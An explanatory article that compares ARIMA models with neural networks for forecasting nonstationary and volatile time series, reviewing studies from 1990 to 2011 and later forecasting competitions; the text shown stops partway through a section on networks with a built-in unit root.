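# Why neural networks and ARIMA models disagree on volatile and nonstationary data

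## ARIMA models, neural networks and the terms of the comparison

A time series is a set of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as monthly passenger numbers or daily share prices. Forecasters estimate its next values from those already recorded, and since about 1990 researchers have compared ARIMA models with neural networks for this task. An ARIMA model is a linear formula that forecasts a series, usually after differencing, from a weighted sum of the series' past values and past forecast errors. In 1970 the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out the standard way of building one. A neural network is a nonlinear formula with many weights, which a computer adjusts until the formula closely reproduces past data.

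Experiments comparing neural networks with linear models such as ARIMA have given mixed results. In theory, a network should forecast better on nonlinear data and at least as well elsewhere, because with enough weights it can approximate almost any continuous function, including linear ones. In 1996 Hill, O'Connor and Remus reported a competition on real data in which networks did significantly better than traditional methods, but Foster, Collopy and Ungar had got a contrasting result in 1992 using some of the same data. Callen and colleagues, also in 1996, found that linear models did better on 296 short series of company earnings. In the Santa Fe competition, where series ran to several thousand observations, networks mostly did well, but on the one financial series, an exchange rate, the fitted network did no better than predicting no change.

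Faraway and Chatfield reviewed these results in *Time series forecasting with neural networks* (1998) and asked whether a network's success depends on the type of data, the analyst's skill in choosing the network, or the numerical method used to fit it. The networks were all small by present standards. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir write in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (2022) that machine learning has since become the state of the art for many forecasting tasks, largely because organisations now hold huge collections of series to train on. But they still regularly find papers at leading conferences that compare new methods with inadequate benchmarks, so Faraway and Chatfield's question remains open.

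### Stationary series, unit roots and differencing

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations (its correlations with its own earlier values at fixed lags) stay constant over time (Duke University, *Stationarity and differencing*). *Artificial neural networks in time series forecasting* (Allende, Moraga and Salas, 2002) defines this formally as having the same mean μ and variance σ² at every time *t*, and a covariance between values *k* periods apart that depends only on *k*. A stationary series can still fluctuate widely. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of the OTexts online forecasting textbook, classifies the yearly totals of Canadian lynx furs as stationary despite their dramatic rises and crashes, because the cycles have no fixed length and the timing of their peaks can't be predicted.

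To see how a series fails the condition, take one in which each value is a fraction φ of the last value plus a random shock:

$$y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

A shock of 10 adds 10φ to the next value, 10φ² to the one after, and so on. If φ is 0.8, about 1 remains after ten periods, but if φ is 1, all 10 remain permanently. The series is then a random walk, and it has a unit root because the polynomial 1 − φ*z* has its root at 1. Its variance grows with every step, and it drifts for long stretches in ways that look like trends. The best forecast of its next value is its last one, which forecasters call the naive forecast. For seasonal data, they often use the value from one season earlier instead.

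Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous period. For a random walk, these changes are the shocks, which are stationary. OTexts uses Google's daily share price in 2015 as an example. A test whose null hypothesis is stationarity rejects stationarity for the price but not for the daily changes.

Monthly data with a trend take more work. The standard example in this literature is the airline series, which records international airline passengers each month from January 1949 to December 1960. The totals climb from about 100,000 to over 600,000, and the seasonal swing widens in proportion. Analysts first take logarithms, which evens out the swing. They then subtract the value for the same month a year earlier, which removes the seasonal pattern and most of the trend, and finally take the month-to-month change of what is left. With *y* for the logged series, the result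 is

$$y_t - y_{t-1} - y_{t-12} + y_{t-13}$$

The differencing uses up thirteen observations. OTexts also warns that differencing more than necessary creates autocorrelations that were not in the original series.

### The ARIMA model and the Box-Jenkins method

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average, where "integrated" refers to undoing the differencing at the end. If *y′* is the series after *d* rounds of differencing, the ARIMA(*p*,*d*,*q*) model is

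$$y'_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i\, y'_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \theta_j\, \varepsilon_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t$$

The φ terms are the autoregressive part, a regression of the series on its own past. The θ terms adjust the forecast for past errors. If last month's forecast was 10 too low and θ₁ is 0.4, this month's forecast goes up by 4. A random walk is ARIMA(0,1,0). The usual model for the airline series, with ordinary and seasonal differencing, has only two coefficients to estimate.

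The forecaster sets future errors to zero, uses estimates of past errors, and feeds each forecast back into the equation to get the next. The forecasts' long-range shape depends heavily on *d*. They return to the historical mean without differencing, but after one round of differencing they level off at a constant, or follow a straight line if the equation includes *c*.

The Box-Jenkins method builds an ARIMA model in three stages: identification, estimation and checking. To identify the model, the analyst plots the series, transforms it if its variance changes with its level, differences it until it looks stationary, and chooses candidate values of *p* and *q* from the autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations. (A partial autocorrelation is the correlation at a given lag after removing the effect of the shorter lags.) Estimation then finds the coefficients that make the observed data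 most probable. A criterion such as Akaike's, which rewards fit and penalizes each extra coefficient, helps the analyst choose among candidates. Finally, the analyst checks the residuals, which are the model's errors within the sample. If they show a pattern, the model has missed some structure in the data, and the analyst returns to the identification stage.

Choosing an ARIMA model takes a fair amount of judgement. For the exports of the Central African Republic, OTexts fits four different ARIMA models with almost identical scores on the selection criterion, and the default automatic search returns the worst-scoring of the four. Two researchers who both report using ARIMA may therefore have used rather different models.

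### The neural autoregression

The network in most of these comparisons is a neural autoregression. Its inputs are past values of the series and its output is the forecast. Between them sits a layer of hidden units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. With *p* lagged inputs and *H* hidden units, the forecast is

$$\hat y_t = b + \sum_{h=1}^{H} v_h\, z_{h,t}, \qquad z_{h,t} = g\Big(a_h + \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_{ih}\, y_{t-i}\Big)$$

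The function *g* is typically the logistic curve, *g*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

Fitting starts from random weights. The computer forecasts every value in the training data, takes the errors *e*, and sums their squares. It then needs to know how that sum would respond to a small change in each weight, and backpropagation is the method of working this out. For an output weight *v*ₕ the derivative is −2 Σ *e*ₜ *z*ₕ,ₜ. For an input weight *w*ᵢₕ the chain rule gives

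$$-2 \sum_t e_t\, v_h\, z_{h,t}(1 - z_{h,t})\, y_{t-i}$$

The method is called backpropagation because the error passes backwards through the output weight and the slope of the logistic curve. That slope, *z*(1 − *z*), is almost zero when a hidden unit saturates, meaning its output *z* is close to 0 or 1. An optimisation routine uses the derivatives to shift all the weights in a direction that reduces the squared error, and the cycle repeats, often several hundred times.

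Each hidden unit needs *p* input weights, a constant and an output weight, and the output has its own constant, so a network with *H* hidden units has (*p* + 2)*H* + 1 weights. With thirteen lags and four hidden units, the total is 15 × 4 + 1 = 61. Faraway and Chatfield fitted this network to eleven years of the airline series. The first thirteen months serve only as inputs, which leaves 119 months to fit, or about two observations per weight.

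Fitting a network also has no single answer. For a much smaller network, with two inputs and two hidden units, Faraway and Chatfield found that the fitting routine could settle on seven different sets of weights, depending on where it started. Two of these solutions fitted the training data almost equally well, with sums of squared errors of 2.49 and 2.51. But the two hidden units contributed about equally in one solution, while a single unit made nearly all the contribution in the other. The squared errors of their forecasts over the following year differed by a third. Faraway and Chatfield refitted every later model at least 50 times and kept the best fit. Current software, such as the function described in R Documentation's *NNETAR*, fits several networks from random starts and averages their forecasts.

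They compared the instability of the weights to multicollinearity, a familiar problem in linear regression where strong correlation among a model's inputs makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Lagged values of a trending series are one example. If last month's figure and the one before are nearly equal, raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the forecast, so the data are not enough to determine which pair of coefficients is right. Individual weights become hard to interpret before the forecasts suffer, so the forecasts may still be good.

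### Where the two families meet

A network that connects past values directly to the output, with no hidden units, is a linear regression on those values. *Neural network models*, from an earlier edition of the same online textbook, states that a neural autoregression with *p* lags and no hidden units is equivalent to an ARIMA(*p*,0,0) model without the restrictions that keep the model stationary.

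Networks with hidden units can come close to linear as well, since the logistic curve is nearly straight in its middle range. When Faraway and Chatfield plotted the forecasts of their airline networks, the surface was close to flat wherever there were data. So they tried an ordinary regression on the raw passenger figures at lags 1, 12 and 13, and it forecast the final year about as well as the ARIMA model. Its coefficients were 0.78, 1.07 and −0.84, while ordinary plus seasonal differencing amounts to fixing them at 1, 1 and −1. The regression had estimated something close to differencing from the data, and a network with the right lags can in principle do the same.

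The moving-average part of ARIMA is harder to reproduce. A network of the kind described so far is feedforward, which means that nothing it computes at one time step returns as an input at the next, so past forecast errors are not among its inputs. It can only approximate their effect through extra lags. Suppose a series is today's shock plus 0.9 times yesterday's. Rewritten in terms of past values alone, it needs infinitely many of them, and the value from ten periods back still has a weight of about 0.35 in size. Connor, Atlas and Martin, in *Recurrent Networks and NARMA Modeling* (1991), showed that a recurrent network, which does feed its earlier output back in, removes this handicap:

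$$\hat y_t = \sum_h v_h\, g\Big(\sum_i w_{ih}\, y_{t-i} + \sum_j u_{jh}\,(y_{t-j} - \hat y_{t-j})\Big)$$

The terms in brackets at the end are past forecast errors, as in ARIMA. A recurrent network is therefore a nonlinear autoregressive moving-average model, and it extends the feedforward network roughly as a full ARIMA model extends a plain autoregression. The parallel is imperfect because a linear model written in terms of past errors can usually be rewritten in terms of past values, and vice versa, but some nonlinear processes don't allow this. Working on electricity demand, Connor and colleagues found that adding the latest forecast error improved the recurrent network's predictions from average to superior but didn't improve those of linear models.

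### What each method takes for granted

An ARIMA model is appropriate if the differenced series is stationary and depends linearly on its past, and if the remaining errors are independent draws from one distribution with constant variance. The Box-Jenkins method includes checks for these conditions.

Fitting a network involves no such checks. The procedure minimises squared error on whatever data it gets, and advocates have often listed "no assumption of stationarity" among its advantages. This is true of the fitting but does not extend to the forecasts, because the fitted network is still one fixed function of recent values. Its forecasts are good only if that function continues to hold, including at levels the series has not yet reached.

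*Stationarity and Stability of Autoregressive Neural Network Processes* (Leisch, Trapletti and Hornik, 1998) proves that, for a large class of networks, a neural autoregression run forward with random shocks always settles into a stationary pattern, under mild conditions on the shocks. Each logistic hidden unit has an output between 0 and 1, so however high the inputs climb, the forecast stays within a band set by the output weights. A random walk never becomes stationary, so although training can make the network imitate one over the period covered by the data, its forecasts beyond that period will be poor.

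The exception is a network with shortcut connections, which are direct linear links from inputs to output that bypass the hidden units. The shortcut weights alone then determine whether the process is stationary, and with suitable values they reproduce differencing exactly. Leisch and colleagues recommend making a series stationary before training wherever possible. The theorem does not cover the many later networks whose hidden units have no upper bound, though an unbounded function can still extrapolate in the wrong direction.

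In the electricity study, Connor and colleagues trained a feedforward and a recurrent network on the same inputs to predict the load at 5 p.m. The feedforward network fitted the training data better, with a mean squared error of 0.0153 against 0.0179, and it also had a lower error on winters before the training period. In the winter of 1990–91, when demand had grown beyond anything in the training data, its error was higher, at 0.0331 against 0.0311. The difference is small and comes from a single winter, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

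Hewamalage and colleagues point out that ARIMA handles nonstationarity only by differencing the series beforehand, which anyone can also do before training a network. The opposite claim, that ARIMA can cope with nonstationary data and machine learning cannot, is therefore no better. Comparing ARIMA on differenced data with a network on raw data largely tests the effect of differencing.

### Three meanings of "volatile"

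Volatility is the size of the unpredictable movements in a series, and authors in this field call a series volatile for at least three reasons.

Sometimes "volatile" means noisy, in that the unpredictable part of the series is large compared with the predictable part. Such a series may be stationary. No method can forecast the noise, but a model can fit it by mistake, and this risk is greater for a model with 61 weights than for one with two. When there is nothing but noise left to predict, a more flexible model has no advantage. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk and forecast it with several methods after differencing. The typical error was 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine, 1.01 for a random forest and 0.96 for the naive forecast, which is the best possible method for a random walk.

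In other papers the word refers to variance that changes over time, between calm and turbulent periods. Differencing does not stabilize the variance. Taking logarithms does if the variance rises with the level of the series, as in the airline data. For financial returns, econometricians usually turn to GARCH models, in which today's variance depends on past squared shocks and past variance. An ARIMA model and a neural autoregression both forecast the mean, and least-squares fitting counts every squared error equally, so a few turbulent months can dominate the estimates of either. The forecasts may still be sound, but their stated margins of error are less reliable, because a margin that assumes constant variance is too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones.

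A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, such as a sudden shift to a new level. Observations from before the break can make forecasts less accurate, because they describe a process that no longer exists. If the break comes after the last observation, no model can anticipate it from the series alone.

A share price can show all three at once and also have a unit root. The claim that networks do better on volatile data can't really be tested until whoever makes it says which of these they mean by "volatile".

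### Measuring the error

Three measures recur in the comparisons. Each starts from the forecast error, the actual value minus the forecast.

- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, in the units of the series.
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of the errors as a percentage of the actual values.
- Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average absolute error divided by the average absolute error of the naive forecast within the training data.

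Hyndman and Koehler introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006) because percentage errors become infinite or undefined when the series contains zeros. A MASE of 2 means that errors on new data are, on average, twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors on the training data. Forecasters still disagree about which measure is best, and the choice can affect which model is judged more accurate. In the airline series, an error of 10,000 passengers counts equally in the RMSE whatever the month, but it is a 9.6 per cent error in the quietest month and a 1.6 per cent error in the busiest.

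## What the comparisons of 1990 to 2011 reported

Many early comparisons used one or two series that the researchers chose, and most of these favoured networks. Zhao (2009), in *Neural Networks In Business Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 41 papers and listed wins for networks on cattle and wheat prices, on flour prices in three cities and on monthly airline traffic. Faraway and Chatfield's airline study is an exception. A win on a single series is hard to interpret because the network may suit that series, or its builder may have tried many networks and reported the best.

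Comparisons on a shared collection of series are more informative, because when two teams get opposite results from the same data, the data alone cannot explain the difference.

### The M-competition series

Most of these comparisons drew on the first M-competition, a public forecasting contest whose results Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982. The contest used 1,001 annual, quarterly and monthly series from companies, industries and national statistics. Contestants forecast the last 6 values of each annual series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. Building Box-Jenkins models by hand took so much work that the organisers wanted them for only 111 series, every ninth one in the list. Those 111 series later became a standard test for neural networks.

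The Box-Jenkins forecasts had not done especially well in 1982. One of the organisers' main conclusions was that complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones, and a year later Pack and Downing wrote a conference paper titled "Why Didn't Box-Jenkins Win (Again)?" A network that matches Box-Jenkins on these series may therefore still be less accurate than a simple method such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the most weight to recent ones.

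### Sharda and Patil's test against Autobox

Ramesh Sharda and Rajendra Patil of Oklahoma State University published one of the first large tests in 1990. They used 75 of the 111 series, after considering Pack and Downing's advice on which ones did not suit the Box-Jenkins method. They concluded that a simple network forecast about as well as Autobox, a commercial program that carries out the Box-Jenkins stages automatically. Patil's 1990 master's thesis, *Neural Networks as Forecasting Experts*, describes the test in detail and repeats it with a second training program.

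The networks took two years of past values as input, which was 24 values for a monthly series, 8 for a quarterly one and 2 for an annual one. They had as many hidden units as inputs. All forecasts were one period ahead and used the actual values up to that point. Autobox ran on its default settings, without the optional step that detects outliers and sudden shifts.

These were large networks for such short series. By the formula in the previous section, a network with 24 inputs and 24 hidden units has 625 weights. Monthly series 913 has only 51 observations. The first 24 serve as inputs and the last 18 are the test set, which leaves nine for training.

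Patil gives the mean absolute percentage error for every series. The averages at the foot of the table are 15.94 per cent for Autobox, 14.92 for the network of the original study and 14.67 for the retrained one, but they do not agree with the rows above them. The table also has only 72 series, although the text mentions 75. Averaging those 72 rows gives different figures:

| Series | Autobox | Original network | Retrained network |
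|---|---|---|---|
| 8 annual | 24.7 | 13.4 | 2.5 |
| 18 quarterly | 18.9 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| 46 monthly | 16.0 | 16.8 | 14.6 |
| All 72 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 12.5 |

For the monthly series, almost two-thirds of the sample, "about as well" is a fair summary. The original network had a lower error than Autobox on 22 of the 46 series, and the retrained one on 27. Autobox had a lower average error than the original network only because of series 409, on which the network's error was 97 per cent and Autobox's was 43. Without that series, the network's average would have been 15.0 per cent and Autobox's 15.4. Patil observed that the networks tended to do badly on the series where Autobox did, so much of the error probably comes from series that are hard to forecast by any method.

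The annual figures are much harder to believe. Patil rescaled each set of inputs so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The network's logistic output also lay between 0 and 1, so after conversion back to the original units, a forecast could never fall outside the range of its inputs. With two annual inputs, it had to lie between the last two values, so on a steadily rising series the network could at best repeat the latest value.

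Autobox modelled series 58 as a random walk, so its forecast was also the latest value, apart from a possible constant drift. The two methods should normally have had similar errors on this series. Patil's table lists errors of 1.3 per cent for the retrained network and 72.6 per cent for Autobox. A gap that large is more likely to come from a mistake, or from a difference in how the errors were calculated, than from any advantage of networks.

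Patil also used the test data to choose the number of hidden units in the retrained network. On the monthly series, networks with 12 inputs had an average test-period error of 14.9 per cent with 6 hidden units, 12.1 with 12, 19.6 with 16 and 21.1 with 24. Patil then used equal numbers of inputs and hidden units, so the later results do not come from a true out-of-sample test.

The spread between the four network sizes is far wider than the gap between Autobox and either network on monthly data. A researcher who had settled in advance on 12 inputs and 24 hidden units might well have published the opposite conclusion. Training may also have gone wrong on more than a dozen series, where the networks with 6, 16 and 24 hidden units have identical errors to two decimal places. This would happen if their output units had saturated, so that all three returned the highest or lowest of their inputs.

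### Short memory and long horizons

Tang, Almeida and Fishwick (1991) tried to explain the inconsistent results of earlier studies by the memory of the series, which is roughly how long one value keeps influencing later ones. In the φ model of the previous section, memory is long when φ is close to 1 and short when it is close to 0.

In one comparison on three series of differing complexity, neural networks and Box-Jenkins models did about equally well on series with long memory, and networks did better on series with short memory. Tang and Fishwick (1993), in *Feedforward Neural Nets as Models for Time Series Forecasting*, reported the same pattern on 16 series.

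Tang and colleagues attributed some of the ties to the similarity of the two models, which are most alike when the network's hidden units stay in their nearly linear range.

The advantage on short-memory series is more puzzling. If recent values carry little information about the next one, no model can use them to forecast well. A network can do better only if the series depends on its past in some nonlinear way that the autocorrelations miss, or if the Box-Jenkins model was poor. Three series are too few to show which explanation is right, and sixteen are not many once they are split into two groups. Patil also writes that networks beat Autobox on all the seasonal series with short memory, but does not identify them.

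Tang and Fishwick suggested that networks may also have an advantage in long-range forecasting, because a network can have a separate output for each future period, while an early mistake in an ARIMA model carries over into the later forecasts. In a 1991 doctoral thesis, Kang compared networks with Autobox on 50 M-competition series. According to Zhao, Kang found that networks often did better beyond a certain number of periods ahead, though some researchers disagree.

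Patil also built networks with several outputs. When they predicted eight quarters at once from the previous four, the average error rose from 9.0 per cent for the first quarter to 18.5 per cent for the eighth. Patil left the comparison with Box-Jenkins forecasts for later work. On monthly data, networks with 12 months of input did better than those with 24 when they predicted up to six months, but worse when they predicted eight months or more. Sharda and Patil had used 24 inputs in their one-month-ahead comparison with Autobox, so a smaller network might have done better.

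### Opposite results from the same collection

In 1992 Foster, Collopy and Ungar tested neural networks on 181 annual and 203 quarterly series from the M-competition. Networks that forecast the series directly did significantly worse than the conventional methods.

Four years later, Hill, O'Connor and Remus (1996), in *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using the subset of 111 series. They fitted networks under the competition's ground rules and compared their absolute percentage errors with those of six rivals on 1,451 forecasts at several horizons. The rivals were Box-Jenkins, two versions of exponential smoothing, a naive forecast, human judgement from graphs, and a combination of several methods. Experts in each technique had already made these forecasts for the original competition. The networks did significantly better than the traditional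 methods on monthly and quarterly series and comparably on annual series.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Foster and colleagues had no monthly series, so their results do not contradict Hill's monthly results. The disagreement on annual data is fairly small, since one team found networks worse and the other found them no better. The main conflict is over quarterly data, where Foster and colleagues had 203 series and Hill and colleagues had only about twenty. A sample of twenty could easily be unrepresentative, but this cannot fully explain the conflict if the difference that Hill and colleagues found was more than chance.

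Hill and colleagues also found that networks did particularly well on discontinuous series, which have abrupt jumps, and noted that theory had suggested this. A hidden unit with large weights switches almost instantly from 0 to 1 when its input crosses a threshold. A network can therefore represent a process that behaves differently above and below a certain level, which a linear model cannot. This ability does not help the network predict a one-off jump with an outside cause.

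### An attempt to repeat Hill's result

Zhao considered the 1996 study one of the most successful applications of networks to forecasting, called its design exemplary, and set out to replicate it directly. The replication is valuable because it kept the same data and general design, so it could differ from the original mainly in how the networks were built and fitted.

As in the original study, networks looked like a good approach for discontinuous series and for certain nonlinear ones, but the improvements were much smaller than those Hill and colleagues had reported. Zhao reports this without error figures, so we can't tell how much of the original advantage remained.

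Zhao mainly suspected the stopping rules, which end training, ideally before the network begins to fit the noise. According to Zhao, the rules in the 1996 study had high variance, and the paper did not describe them, or the networks in general, well enough for others to reproduce them easily. If the stopping point varies a lot from run to run, forecast accuracy is likely to vary too, and an unusually good set of runs could account for part of a large improvement.

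Alternatively, Hill and colleagues may have had a better procedure that Zhao could not reconstruct from the published description. Zhao concedes that nobody can tell which features of the original networks produced their apparent superiority. Either way, a forecaster who built a similar network from the 1996 paper could not count on gains of the same size. Zhao advises practitioners to proceed cautiously and remain somewhat sceptical of the claimed benefits.

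### The M3 and NN3 competitions

In the studies so far, the people who built the networks also scored them, and they could look up the values the networks were meant to predict. An open competition avoids this problem because entrants submit their forecasts without seeing the actual values.

Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published the results of the third M-competition, M3, in 2000. It was much larger than the first, with 3,003 series and 24 methods. The organisers had approached neural network researchers, but only one took part, and that entry performed worse than simple statistical methods. Fitting a network to every series took a great deal of computing at the time, which put other researchers off. The result is good evidence about one automatic procedure, but not about how a different network would have performed.

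Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos then organised NN3, a competition for neural networks and other computationally intensive methods, and published the full results in 2011. It used 111 series from the same sources as M3. The best networks were about as accurate as the best established methods but needed much more computation. Many other networks did considerably worse than simple methods.

Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, summarise NN3 more harshly, writing that ARIMA and other standard methods still outperformed autoregressive neural networks. The two accounts are compatible if the first describes the best entries and the second the more typical ones. The typical entry is probably the better guide for a forecaster, who can't know in advance which network will do best. Kourentzes, in *Advances in forecasting with artificial neural networks*, describes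 a similar tension in the wider literature. Networks had beaten established benchmarks in many studies, but much scepticism remained about the reliability of their forecasts.

Networks and the conditions for training them have improved a great deal since then. In the M5 competition of 2020, machine-learning methods took the top places in forecasting about 42,000 related series of Walmart sales. Several of the leading entries trained one model on many series together, whereas the studies in this section mostly fitted a separate network to each series.

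### Differences in design

| Study | Series | Compared with | Result for networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharda and Patil, with details from Patil | 75 from the M-competition | Autobox | About equal, one period ahead |
| Kang | 50 from the M-competition | Autobox | Often better at longer horizons |
| Tang and colleagues | 3 | Box-Jenkins | Better with short memory, equal with long |
| Tang and Fishwick | 16 | Box-Jenkins | Better with short memory, equal with long |
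| Foster and colleagues | 384 from the M-competition, none monthly | Conventional methods | Significantly worse |
| Hill and colleagues | 111 from the M-competition | Six methods, including Box-Jenkins | Better on monthly and quarterly series, comparable on annual |
| Zhao | The same 111 | Design of Hill and colleagues | Same pattern, much smaller gains |
| M3 | 3,003 | 23 other methods | One entry, worse than simple methods |
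| NN3 | 111 from the sources of M3 | Established methods | Best entries about equal, many worse |

The results differ partly because the studies compared networks with different methods. Sharda and Patil compared their network only with Autobox, while the M3 competition also included simple methods. A network can match Autobox and still forecast less accurately than exponential smoothing, so the two results do not contradict each other. Because such comparisons lacked clear criteria, Adya and Collopy drew up eleven guidelines for evaluating them in *How effective are neural networks at forecasting and prediction?* (1998).

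The mix of annual, quarterly and monthly data matters too. Many of the annual series among the 111 have only about 20 observations, while some of the monthly ones have more than 100. If networks need more data than linear models, a study without monthly series will tend to favor the linear models. Callen and colleagues' result on short series of company earnings is consistent with this. Monthly series also count for more when a study pools all its forecasts, because under the competition's rules each monthly series contributes 18 forecasts and each annual series only 6. Series length explains less of the conflict over quarterly data, because both teams used series from the same collection.

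Neural networks' advantage on discontinuous series may depend partly on how well the ARIMA models they are compared with handle jumps. Sharda and Patil ran Autobox without its search for sudden shifts. An analyst who spots a shift can add a term for it to an ARIMA model so that it doesn't distort the other coefficients. Hill and colleagues' finding is less open to this objection because the Box-Jenkins forecasts they used came from experts, who could have made such adjustments.

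The choice of error measure can reverse a result even when the forecasts stay the same. Zhao cites a 1995 comparison by Kuo and Reitsch in which networks had a lower standard error than multiple regression but a higher mean absolute deviation. Standard error squares the errors and so gives large ones extra weight, while mean absolute deviation counts each error in proportion to its size. The networks seem to have avoided large errors but made more moderate ones. With percentage errors, one badly forecast series can also outweigh many small differences elsewhere, as series 409 did in Patil's data.

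The best-supported explanation is how researchers chose and fitted their networks. Patil's average error rose from 12 to 21 per cent when only the number of hidden units changed, and Zhao got much smaller gains than Hill and colleagues from the same series. Thielbar and Dickey showed by simulation that fitting can be difficult even under ideal conditions. They generated series of 1,000 observations from a very small network, with one lag, one hidden unit and a shortcut connection, and tried to recover its five coefficients. The fitting routine often failed to converge, even when it started from the true values. When it did converge, some estimates were near 100 or −100, although no true coefficient was larger than 8 in absolute value.

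Their explanation is that the data may contain very little information about the nonlinear part. A hidden unit has a visible effect only if the series regularly passes through the range where that unit responds, and some of the simulated series stayed outside it. In a large part of the simulation, where the hidden unit and the shortcut pushed the forecast in the same direction, a plain linear autoregression fitted almost as well as the true network. Different sets of weights then fit the data almost equally well, so the starting point and the stopping rule largely determine which set a researcher gets. Two researchers could honestly report opposite results after fitting networks of the same size to the same series.

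## Trends, unit roots and seasonality

The early comparisons also differed in how they prepared the series for the network. ARIMA users routinely difference a trending series. Network builders have sometimes differenced it, sometimes subtracted a fitted line, and sometimes used the raw values. In *Advances in forecasting with artificial neural networks*, Kourentzes and Crone reviewed 126 papers and found that about four in five gave no details of preprocessing. Of the 25 or so that did, 13 had removed the trend, the seasonal pattern or both. It is therefore often hard to tell whether a published conclusion applies to networks in general or only to networks trained on raw data.

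### Carrying a trend forward

Suppose a company's yearly sales averaged 100 over the training period, with a standard deviation of 10, and have since climbed to 130. The latest rise was 4. An ARIMA(1,1,0) model with a constant of 1 and a coefficient of 0.5 forecasts each change from the one before. It forecasts the next change as 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the one after as 2.5 and the third as 2.25. Adding these in turn to the last level gives 133, 135.5 and 137.75, and in the long run the forecast rises by 2 a year. The model uses the level of 130 only when it adds the changes up, so it would forecast the same changes from a level of 1,130.

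Now take a very small neural autoregression fitted to the levels. Let *x* be the latest sales figure, measured in standard deviations from the training mean, and let the network be

$$f(x) = 2\tanh(x/2)$$

The tanh function has the same S shape as the logistic curve but runs from −1 to 1. The same network written with a logistic hidden unit has an output weight of 4 and a constant of −2. The network's slope at zero is 1, so near the training mean its forecasts are close to the naive forecast.

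| Last sales figure | *x* | *f*(*x*) | Forecast of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 104.9 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.92 | 109.2 |
| 120 | 2 | 1.52 | 115.2 |
| 130 | 3 | 1.81 | 118.1 |

The output can never reach 2, which corresponds to sales of 120. When sales have risen to 130, the network therefore forecasts a fall of almost 12, and its error grows with every further year of growth. If each forecast becomes the next input, the network produces 118.1, 114.4 and 112.3, and continues back towards the training mean. This is an example of the theorem by Leisch and colleagues that such networks always settle into a stationary pattern.

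Smaller input weights and larger output weights delay the flattening by keeping the hidden unit in the straight part of its curve. Drossu and Obradovic (1996), in *Prediction*, calculated how closely logistic units can copy a linear autoregression when the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The largest relative error is 8 per cent with a slope parameter of 1, as in the example above, 2 per cent with a slope of 0.5, and 0.08 per cent with a slope of 0.1. At a slope of 0.1, the example network would return 2.98 for an input of 3, and its ceiling would be 20 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2. But the fitting routine won't necessarily produce such weights, because the training data contain no information about levels far outside their range.

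Thielbar and Dickey derived the limits for a network with one lag and a shortcut connection. If the shortcut has weight ρ, the constant is α₀ and the tanh units have output weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then repeated forecasts without noise end up between

$$\frac{\alpha_0 - \sum_j |\lambda_j|}{1-\rho} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\alpha_0 + \sum_j |\lambda_j|}{1-\rho}$$

This holds for 0 ≤ ρ < 1. The example network has no shortcut, so its limits are −2 and 2. A shortcut with a weight of 0.9 would widen them to −20 and 20, and the limits grow without bound as ρ approaches 1.

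Some researchers have scaled the data to leave room for growth. Kourentzes and Crone describe how Lachtermacher and Fuller scaled the series as if its range were twice as wide, so that future values beyond the historical extremes would still fit on the curve. Nobody had explained why a factor of two should be enough, and a series that keeps growing will eventually exceed any fixed range.

### Differenced inputs and piecewise-linear units

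Fitting the same network to the yearly changes avoids the problem. If sales rose by between 1 and 5 a year in the training period and still do, the inputs stay in the range the network was fitted on, whatever level sales have reached. The forecaster adds the predicted change to the last level, as in ARIMA. The hidden units now limit the predicted growth in one year rather than the level, so the level can rise indefinitely. This works only if the changes are stable. When a series grows by a steady percentage, its changes grow too, so the forecaster has to take logarithms first.

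Drossu and Obradovic did both in their experiments, for the linear models and the networks. One of their series recorded the sizes of 2,000 frames of compressed video. They fitted the models to the first 1,000 frames and tested them on the rest. The best linear model used six lags, and the best network was only slightly more accurate. On these data, little difference remained between the methods once both received the same stationary inputs.

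The other remedy is to change the hidden units. Since the 2010s most networks have used rectified linear units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough to copy the naive forecast exactly, at every level:

$$x = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

A network of such units is piecewise linear, so beyond the training data it continues in a straight line, with whatever slope the fitted weights give it. This removes the ceiling but doesn't ensure that the extrapolation is right. Suppose the network is correct at *x* = 2 but its slope beyond that point is 0.9 when it should be 1. At *x* = 6 it returns 5.6 instead of 6. With a slope of 1.1 it returns 6.4, and if the forecasts are fed back as inputs, they soon diverge upwards.

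Networks with bounded hidden units can also produce runaway forecasts if they have shortcut connections. According to Thielbar and Dickey, Teräsvirta found in 2005 that neural autoregressions estimated without constraints tended to give explosive forecasts, and removed the worst forecasts only by adjusting models by hand or filtering out bad estimates.

Simulations in *Forecasting Nonstationary and Nearly Nonstationary Time Series Using Machine Learning Methods* (Vaičiūnaitė, 2021) show the contrast between bounded and unbounded units. Each value in the simulated series is 1.01 or 1.02 times the last one plus a shock, so the series explode, mostly in the test period. A feedforward network with rectified linear units, which are unbounded, followed the rise to some extent. A recurrent network and a support vector machine did not follow it at all, and their errors were about three times as large.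 Both had bounded designs that had performed best when tuned on an earlier, stable series. The recurrent network had logistic units, and the support vector machine had a bell-shaped function that fades to zero away from the training data. The ARIMA models had by far the smallest errors.

### Networks with a unit root built in

A network can also contain the differencing. Leisch and colleagues fixed the weights of the shortcut connections so that the network forecasts the change and adds it to the last value in one step:

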